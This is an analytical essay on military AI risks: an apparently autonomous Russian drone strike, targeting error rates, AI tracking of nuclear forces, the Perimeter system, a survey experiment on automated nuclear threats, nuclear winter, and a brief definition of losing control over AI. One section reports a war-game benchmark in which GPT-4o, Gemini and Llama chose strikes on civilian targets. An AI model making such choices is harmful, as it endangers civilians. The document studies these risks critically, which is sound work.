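People approved the target in the Minab case, but a drone apparently chose its own in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how a small Russian drone approached a petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that its software was meant to pick the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

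The investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined. They did find a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and that Nvidia does not sell in Russia. Its unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reasonably points out that a missing antenna proves little, since such a drone could be following a preset route. The code is much better evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian description of it. Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs of two other drones, but this does not show what the software did on the fatal flight.

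Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Some headlines broadened this to a world first for autonomous weapons in general. Such weapons may have killed soldiers earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian troops without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

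On July 6, a technical fault kept the drone from getting around a building near the petrol station, and it exploded at the wall. But civilians were in danger because the operators had chosen to target a petrol station in a city. If the software had worked, the drone would have blown up propane tanks there, possibly killing more people.

### Error rates and volume

A more accurate army can still make more mistakes if it also attacks more targets. In an invented example, a headquarters strikes 20 targets a week and gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 2 wrong strikes. New software halves the error rate to 5% but lets the headquarters strike 500 targets a week, so wrong strikes rise to 25. The error rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep wrong strikes at 2.

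But if the headquarters was going to strike 500 targets anyway, the software prevents 25 of the 50 wrong strikes it would have made at the old error rate. Much of the disagreement about AI targeting is about which comparison is right, and that depends on whether commanders use the software to check a fixed list of targets better or to write a longer list. In Iran they seem to have written a longer list, though a defender could reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner.

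A higher volume of targets also leaves less time to check each one. Five reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can spend ten hours on each target if there are 20 a week, but only 24 minutes if there are 500. The error rate after review may therefore rise even as the software improves.

### How language models choose targets

Armed forces do not publish error rates for their targeting software, so researchers have tested commercial models in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had the language models GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 (Google) and Llama 3.1 (Meta) play out an air conflict. In each run, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets (those with both civil and military uses,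 such as bridges). Each model played 30 runs across three regions.

Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets and used averages from past attacks to estimate how many deaths each strike on a civilian or dual-use target might cause. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
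|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average number of estimated deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A planning tool that revises its advice over many rounds could show the same trend, and a test with a single question would miss it.

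Civilian strikes were a small share of all choices. Six countries each made three choices on each of 14 turns, or 252 per run, and even Llama's average was less than 2% of them. The sample is also small, and the only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes is between Llama and Gemini. Drinkall concedes that including so many strikes in the list of options may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same scenario, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all three, and none of the three had the additional training that a military version might get. The benchmark is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of a system like Maven.

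### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

Some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. According to Kramer, they reason that an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera and recognition software can decide whether to strike. If a bus pulls up at a crossroads after a gun crew has fired, the shell will land anyway. A drone could turn away if its designers had trained it to recognise a bus and abort. The Zaporizhzhia drone, however, had apparently been trained to find propane tanks, so its ability to recognise objects did not make it safer for people nearby.

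Software can also look for civilians before anyone launches a weapon. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), proposed tools that would warn operators when people enter a target area or when a building bears a protective symbol. Such tools would have plenty of video to search. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, though the stated purpose was to find targets.

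The Minab strike partly supports this view. A program that compared the database entry with recent satellite images might well have detected a football field. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin, consisting mostly of engineering proposals and statements from people close to the programmes. A comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, in similar fighting, would settle the matter, but no armed force seems to have published one. Even if AI reduced deaths per strike, total deaths could rise if it also led to more strikes.

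### The upper edge of the tier

The Minab strike was a disaster, but its direct harm is tactical on the three-tier scale. The United States and Iran went to war that same day, so the deaths gave neither government a new reason to start a war. For the same reason, the harm from thousands of wrongly chosen targets in one campaign could still be tactical.

Large drone swarms are harder to classify as a tactical risk. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, and those used in combat so far seem to be small. Firstpost relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that set the timing of their strike on a Russian position themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that much larger groups could become weapons of mass killing, because a few people could launch thousands of drones that need no pilots. Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone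 Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that some swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, since they could kill on a large scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

*Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (Scharre, 2017) counters that defenders would develop countermeasures, some as simple as nets, and that governments have little reason to mass-produce drones for killing civilians. Maas and colleagues' doubts about production are less convincing now that Ukraine alone makes more than a million small drones a year, although few of those are autonomous. Getting drones to a distant city is probably harder than producing them, because most small drones have a short range and someone would have to bring them close without being noticed.

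Like any other weapon, a drone swarm can pose a tactical or strategic risk depending on how it is used. Destroying a brigade in an existing war would be tactical, while an attack on a capital city that could bring in the victim's allies would be strategic. If a government classifies swarms as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear and chemical weapons, it may consider a nuclear response to them legitimate. It could then change its plans when a rival decides to deploy a swarm, even before the swarm is used.

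## Strategic risks: pressure on states to strike first or widen a war

The main difference between strategic and tactical risks is that a system can create strategic risks even when it works as intended, because a rival government may change its war plans in response. Better data or more careful checking might have prevented the errors involved in the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike. But sensors and software that track a rival's missile submarines create pressure to strike first because they work, and greater accuracy would increase the danger.

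There are four main ways AI could add to the pressure on states to strike first or widen a war. It could help them find hidden missiles and submarines, speed up conventional war, encourage leaders to give up direct control of their nuclear weapons, and make governments expect to lose less by fighting. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the submarine case as an example of nuclear risk that comes from seeking an advantage over a rival.

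### Tracking forces that survive by hiding

Nuclear powers protect part of their arsenals by hiding it. Submarines stay underwater, and mobile launchers (large trucks that carry and fire missiles) move between forests, tunnels and garages. If an enemy can find these forces, it may be able to destroy them before they fire. Strategists call an attack on nuclear forces a counterforce strike.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran a Pentagon office for emerging capabilities until 2024, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how AI could help find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Drones could watch launchers for long periods while software combined their video with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers in near real time. A state could also place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland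 and the United Kingdom, to get early warning when a submarine passed through. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep a near-continuous watch on most areas where mobile missiles are likely to be.

Better tracking can also let an attacker use conventional weapons in place of nuclear ones. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States might have to set aside two or three nuclear weapons for one launcher in a forest, because its information on the launcher's position might be out of date. With better tracking, a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy the launcher instead. Vaddi sees a possible benefit, since the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. The launcher's owner has less reason to welcome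 the change, because an enemy that can destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons can begin a disarming attack without breaking the taboo on nuclear use.

### An example with 20 launchers

A hypothetical example shows how good the tracking has to be. State A wants to destroy state B's 20 mobile launchers, which carry one missile each. A has a probability p of finding and destroying any one launcher. Assume for now that destroying one launcher doesn't change the chance of destroying the others. On average, 20 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰.

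If p is 0.5, about 10 launchers survive on average, and the chance that none does is about one in a million. If p is 0.9, about 2 survive, and the chance that none does is about 12%. A needs a p of about 0.966 for an even chance of destroying all 20, and about 0.997 for a 95% chance.

Moving the launchers lowers p. If A finds each launcher with probability 0.9, but there is only a 0.6 chance that the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives, p falls to 0.54 and about 9 launchers survive.

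Decoys help B if A has too few weapons to hit everything it finds. Suppose B adds 20 decoys to its 20 launchers, and A's software can't tell them apart. A finds nine in ten of the 40 objects but has only 20 weapons, each of which destroys its target. A will hit about 10 launchers and 10 decoys, so about 10 launchers survive. If A had 40 weapons, it could shoot at everything it found, and the decoys would save no launchers.

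The assumption of independence matters most. B's crews may all follow the same drill and report over the same radio network, so A may find every launcher if it has worked out the drill or broken into the network. A may also find none if its own data links fail. In the extreme case, A destroys all 20 launchers with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1.

| Case | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
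|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.5 | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| Independent, p = 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.9 to find, 0.6 still there | 9.2 | about 1 in 225,000 |
| 20 decoys, A has 20 weapons | about 10 | far below 1 in a billion |
| All or nothing, p = 0.9 | 2 | 90% |

The all-or-nothing case has the same average as the independent case, but the chance of a clean sweep rises from 12% to 90%. With p at 0.5, it would rise from one in a million to one in two. B therefore gets little security from having many launchers if it hides them all the same way. A also takes a bigger gamble, because it now has a 10% chance of facing all 20 missiles.

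A may not need to destroy every launcher if it also has missile defences. The newsletter writer pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that these would make an imperfect strike more tolerable. If p is 0.9 and A's defences stop 80% of the missiles that B launches, the chance that no missile lands is about 67%.

The same example illustrates the pressure to strike first. Suppose A has no missile defences and believes that B will soon fire all its missiles with probability q. If A waits, it can expect 20q missiles to hit it. If A strikes first and B fires whatever is left, A can expect 20 × (1 − p). On this measure, striking first looks better whenever q is greater than 1 − p. When p is 0.5, A would have to think an attack by B more likely than not, but when p is 0.9, a probability of just over 10% would be enough.

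This calculation exaggerates the pressure, because real leaders do more than minimise the average number of missiles. A leader who expects to lose two cities by striking first has strong reasons to keep looking for a way out of the crisis. But B can do the same calculation. It may respond by scattering its launchers or raising their alert level, and A may take that as a sign that B is about to fire. A then raises its estimate of q, even though neither side has made a technical mistake.

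### Whether hidden forces can stay hidden

Experts disagree about how high p could get. Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make it high enough. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the owner did everything possible to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have little room for batteries or equipment, and data is hard to send through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow passages, would require a very large number of sensors.

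The policy researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that more sensor data won't solve the attacker's problem. Lin (2025) explains his two reasons in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name. One is that some of the data will be wrong, by accident or because the enemy planted it. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, but a theory based on the reports would be no more reliable than they are.

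Geist's other reason, from computer science, is that many different situations on the ground could have produced the same sensor readings, and the work of finding the right one can grow faster than the available computing power. If two satellite pictures taken an hour apart each show 20 identical trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks between them. Computers can find the best match between two pictures quickly, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more.

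Lin points out that this difficulty applies only to the worst cases. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. When there are only 20 launchers to follow, unreliable data is probably the bigger obstacle.

The hiding side can also use AI. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate an attack on them and test countermeasures. Lin notes that Geist expects AI to be most useful for this purpose. Hiding sides also found countermeasures in earlier competitions. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, clouds of metal strips called chaff, and low flying.

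Geist calls the extreme version of this a "fog of war machine". Karadeniz writes in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), that it would combine techniques such as AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view that such deception helps nuclear deterrence hold with the fear that very advanced AI could make a disarming strike possible.

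However, deception can protect the launchers without preventing the attack. If state A's software estimates p at 0.95, A's leaders will think they have a 36% chance of destroying all 20 launchers. If decoys and false signals have actually reduced p to 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 27,000. Some of B's missiles would almost certainly survive, but A might still attack because it believed the software, since deception deters an attacker only if the attacker suspects it.

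The two former officials ChinaTalk interviewed disagree about how soon AI might expose submarines. Vaddi does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, though he says that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, is "profoundly worried". He doesn't think the United States can count on hiding its submarines even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines, but he wants planners to prepare for the possibility that they will be easier to find than expected.

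Horowitz and Geist seem to have the better case for large, varied arsenals in the near term, because an attacker would have to solve several different tracking problems at once. Small forces are more exposed. Britain, for example, normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol. If an attacker had a 50% chance of finding and destroying each launcher (p = 0.5), it would almost certainly fail to destroy all 20 launchers in a force of 20 independent ones, but it would have an even chance of destroying that one submarine.

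An agreement not to track each other's submarines would help, but Lin considers it very unlikely. States can use satellites to count missile silos and watch shipyards, but not to see what a computer program does. Inspectors could examine the code, but a state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Vaddi adds that the United States wants its rivals to have secure second-strike forces in peacetime but would want to be able to find those forces in a nuclear war, so it would not want to give up the tracking technology.

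### Faster wars and cheaper decisions to fight

AI could also put pressure on leaders even if it finds no launchers. If software lets armies choose targets and move forces much faster, leaders may fear losing a conventional war, or being killed in it, before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes that this fear could push states towards two dangerous practices. One is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The other is pre-delegation, which means authorising lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

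The danger depends partly on which weapons a state has. Missiles in silos can't move, so a government that expects to lose them has a reason to fire on warning, and a false alarm could then start a war. Lin observes that a state could reduce this danger by getting rid of its silo-based missiles, though he takes no position on whether it should.

Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide. If enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and better analysis cuts the time needed to confirm the launch from ten minutes to two, the head of government has eight more minutes to think. Horowitz also points out that nuclear war plans have always allowed for defeat in a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

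AI may also make a government more willing to fight. Drones put fewer of its soldiers in danger, so it may face less opposition at home. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect the decision to go to war. An automated defence could start the fighting, for example by responding to a cyber attack or through a clash between two autonomous underwater vehicles. Or a decision-support system could give leaders predictions and recommendations about whether to fight. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake these for the product of careful judgment and hand over responsibility for the decision.

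Predictions may also make war look less damaging by covering only the part that is easy to predict. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, imagines a computer that predicts with 97% certainty that a strike will kill a country's leader but can't reliably predict who will take power or whether there will be unrest. A government that focuses too much on the 97% will underestimate the damage that follows.

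This mechanism has less evidence than the others. Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", but that is a forecast. Cheap drones could also make restraint easier, because a government that loses one has no dead crew to avenge.

### Perimeter and the delegation of launch authority

The best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed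 the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

People therefore remained part of the process. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes a system in which three officers in the bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining Soviet missiles. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still exist.

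Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, regard Perimeter as a defensive system, because it was supposed to guarantee retaliation. It might even have had a calming effect, since a leader who is sure the country's missiles will retaliate without him has less reason to fire them at the first warning. But if the sensors and the communications link fail together, the officers in the bunker may believe their country is already in ruins.

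In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed a Dead Hand of its own. Their proposal has little support in Washington. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits.

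McGuire attributes the difference between the two countries to how much each trusts its own forces. The United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and expects its officers to follow a launch order. In his view, Russia has less confidence in its people and so benefits more from automation. Horowitz argues more generally that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and so may prefer a machine that will not disobey.

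### An experiment with automated nuclear threats

A state could also use an automated system to make an opponent back down in a crisis. It is difficult to threaten a nuclear-armed opponent convincingly, because the opponent knows that carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer may similarly force the opponent to back down, because the state can no longer choose to hold back.

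Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). Their scenario takes place in 2030, after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia has invaded Estonia, which NATO countries have promised to defend. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions and, in the automated one, that the system is on.

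The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support British participation in the attack. The first sample was 800 citizens surveyed in September 2023. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, says about 400 of them read each version of the threat.

A second group of citizens took part in February 2024. For this group, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because its strong wording might have produced the effect. They used the milder wording again for the MPs in October 2024. Because only 117 MPs took part, each read both versions, in random order.

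| Effect of automating the threat | Citizens, 2023 (800) | Citizens, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for the NATO attack | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

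In the 2023 sample, 20% strongly opposed joining the attack when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. But 42% to 47% supported the attack, depending on the version, so many were willing to join it despite the automated threat. Automation also had no significant effect on how threatening respondents found Russia or on their support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to increase both, which would be a disadvantage for the country making the threat. They suggest that concern about Russia was already too high to rise much.

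The theory behind the experiment was that automation makes a threat more believable and that people therefore back down. Only the 2023 sample showed both effects. The MPs became less willing to attack even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify. Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed them after seeing the results, so they still need to be tested.

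In the scenario, two trusted governments also told participants that the machine was on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince its opponents that it had switched on a system they could not inspect and had not kept a secret way to turn it off, which is one of the hardest parts of making such a threat. Answering a survey is also very different from making the decision in office, and the results may not hold outside Britain. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an automated threat could give a state some leverage, but it doesn't show how much.

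Even a small gain could tempt a government that thinks it is losing a crisis. Russia has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China. If two rivals both automated their threats, neither could back down.

### Which states take risks with AI

Horowitz's main argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is that a state's willingness to accept such dangers depends chiefly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that expects its submarines to survive an attack gains little from a faster or more automatic launch system and takes on the risk of an accident. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first hour has more to gain from speed and may tolerate a less reliable system.

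Horowitz sees signs of this in current policy. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and in 2016 the general in charge of the US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a large nuclear weapon, although outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than states with secure arsenals do.

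Horowitz's argument allows for both optimism and pessimism about any one technology. An uncrewed submarine or bomber could have an accident in a crisis because nobody aboard could use judgment. But it could also stay away from its base for months, which might make a small nuclear power more confident that some of its weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution everywhere. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders usually want to keep their options open. The exception is a leader who gains by giving up an option, as in the experiment on automated threats.

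Russia fits the argument only partly. Its nuclear arsenal is one of the world's two largest and includes missile submarines, so it should be fairly confident that it could retaliate. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed systems to its conventional forces being weaker than those of the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike can't explain the pattern alone. Horowitz acknowledges there is too little evidence so far to settle the question. In an interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), he adds that AI in nuclear command could be most destabilising at first, while people are still learning to use it.

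If Horowitz is right, progress in tracking could make the other risks worse. When a state learns to follow its rival's launchers, the rival becomes less confident in its arsenal and may respond by automating its warning systems or delegating its launch authority. Both states would then be in more danger. Horowitz proposes that nuclear powers agree to keep human control over launches, but he recognises that the states with the least confidence in their arsenals may be the least willing to sign.

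## Existential risks: outcomes from which humanity could not recover

If two rivals automated their nuclear threats and neither backed down, the resulting war could kill hundreds of millions of people. It would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, applied it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) quote both definitions in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* and point out that they cover more than extinction. Both would include a society that survived but stagnated for ever.

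### Recovery as the dividing line

Definitions of global catastrophic risk usually count victims instead. Maas and colleagues, for example, set the threshold at one million deaths. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set it at about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The two figures are not directly comparable because Grey and Segerie count everyone affected, not only the dead. But they also say that humanity can eventually recover from a catastrophic event but not from an existential one.

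A plague that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. If their descendants rebuilt over the next thousand years, the plague would not have been an existential catastrophe, despite more than seven billion deaths. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Some people find this ranking perverse. It follows from giving great weight to future generations, and anyone who gives them little weight has less reason to place existential risks in a separate tier above strategic ones.

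Permanence is also hard to establish. Fifty years after a collapse, the survivors could not know whether their descendants would recover, so calling the collapse irreversible has to rest on an argument about which means of recovery are left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people go on living, perhaps comfortably, but have lost all real influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it. Recovery requires only keeping or restoring enough capacity for a viable human future, not rebuilding today's institutions.

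### Military AI as a risk factor

Very little military AI could cause such an outcome by itself. A targeting program can kill the wrong people, but it cannot prevent humanity from recovering. Military AI could still be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without directly causing one. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity could probably recover from most such wars, but they could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the development of more dangerous ones.

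Some invented numbers show how a risk factor works. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and the chance of existential catastrophe is 5% if the war happens and 1% if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If military AI raises the chance of war to 30%, the total rises to 2.2%. It also rises to 2.2% if AI doesn't change the chance of war but makes war destructive enough to raise the 5% to 7%. Hotlines between rivals might help in the first case but do little in the second, where limits on weapons would matter more.

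Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a less direct route, in which a race for military AI could discourage cooperation between states, lead developers to skip safety work and divert money from addressing other dangers, even if no system malfunctioned. Their paper sets out plausible causal links but does not measure them, and it leaves out most of AI's benefits. Software that corrected a false missile warning would lower the risk, so a list of harmful effects cannot show whether AI raises the risk overall. The term "risk factor" is also broad enough to include a bad harvest that raised tension between two nuclear powers, and it is not very informative without some idea of how much the factor changes the risk.

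### Large nuclear war

Nuclear war is the most researched of the possible end states. Blast and burns would kill enormous numbers of people, but the main threat to countries far from the fighting is soot, or black carbon, from burning cities. If the soot rises above the weather, rain cannot wash it out, and sunlight heats it so that it climbs further and spreads around the world. It can then block sunlight for years, which cools the land and ruins harvests. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in the 1980s.

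The best-known famine estimates, from 2022, combine models of climate, crops and fisheries. The modellers measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and tested six war scenarios, including these four:

| Soot | War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
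| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | Russia against the United States and its allies, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the 150 Tg case, calories from the main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people respond. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is pessimistic, and that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people. They also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible just enough to survive, about 1,900 calories a day, which may be optimistic for a country in chaos. Under these assumptions, the 47 Tg war could starve 2.5 billion people. In principle, even that war would leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing at home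 and shared food equally across the world.

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the smallest war in the table. Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the usual 5 Tg, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. No simulation produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the upper part of the weather layer, they found roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

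The climate effect of a nuclear war depends largely on how much fuel there is to burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, modelled individual smoke plumes and fed their soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that the Earth's surface cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C in the main example, whereas fires confined to suburbs had little or no effect. Dense city centres hold much more fuel in a small area, so the climate effect could depend on which districts the bombs hit.

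Evidence from real fires hasn't settled the matter. Supporters of the higher estimates point to forest fires in Canada and Australia whose smoke reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and stayed there for months. But those fires put up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. The Los Alamos researchers also cite large forest fires as evidence for their conclusion. Critics object that Los Alamos simulated only a few hours of burning, while sunlight can take days to lift soot into the stratosphere.

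The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the camps. It found that the fires and how societies would react were the most uncertain, and that uncertainty accumulates at every step from detonation to famine. The review also criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today, and judged that a state would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 150 Tg war.

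Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because severe cooling could starve a country that had carried out a successful first strike and so make the threat of one less believable. That interest is a fair reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises, and a study by Livermore, a weapons laboratory, did find cooling. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

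Even the highest estimate doesn't imply extinction. That estimate covers countries that had 6.7 billion people in 2010, and between 1 billion and 1.4 billion would still be alive after two years, about the world's population in the nineteenth century. Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most, partly because Australian wheat still grows well in the model. The worst of the cooling would pass in about a decade. Humanity would go extinct only if something else killed all the survivors.

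One candidate is damage to the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 5 Tg war would cause up to 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over a century. The corresponding estimate of famine deaths is about 3,400 times as high. In the 150 Tg case, they found fewer skin-cancer deaths than without a war because the soot would at first block the ultraviolet light. They used population figures from the year 2000, ignored deaths from the war and famine, and assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before. Nobody has yet quantified what the extra ultraviolet light would do to crops and wildlife, which is the larger unknown.

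Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, give it an extremely low probability. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked. But no society has ever had to recover while every other society was collapsing. The National Academies also mention a possible feedback in which changes to snow and ice bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. People lived through the last ice age, though without farming. A large nuclear war is best described as a global catastrophe with a small and poorly known chance of becoming an existential one. The famine estimates don't support a stronger claim, because they don't cover what happens to the survivors after most countries are in ruins.

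### Loss of control over AI systems that command force

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether the loss has to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for cases with no clear path back to control.

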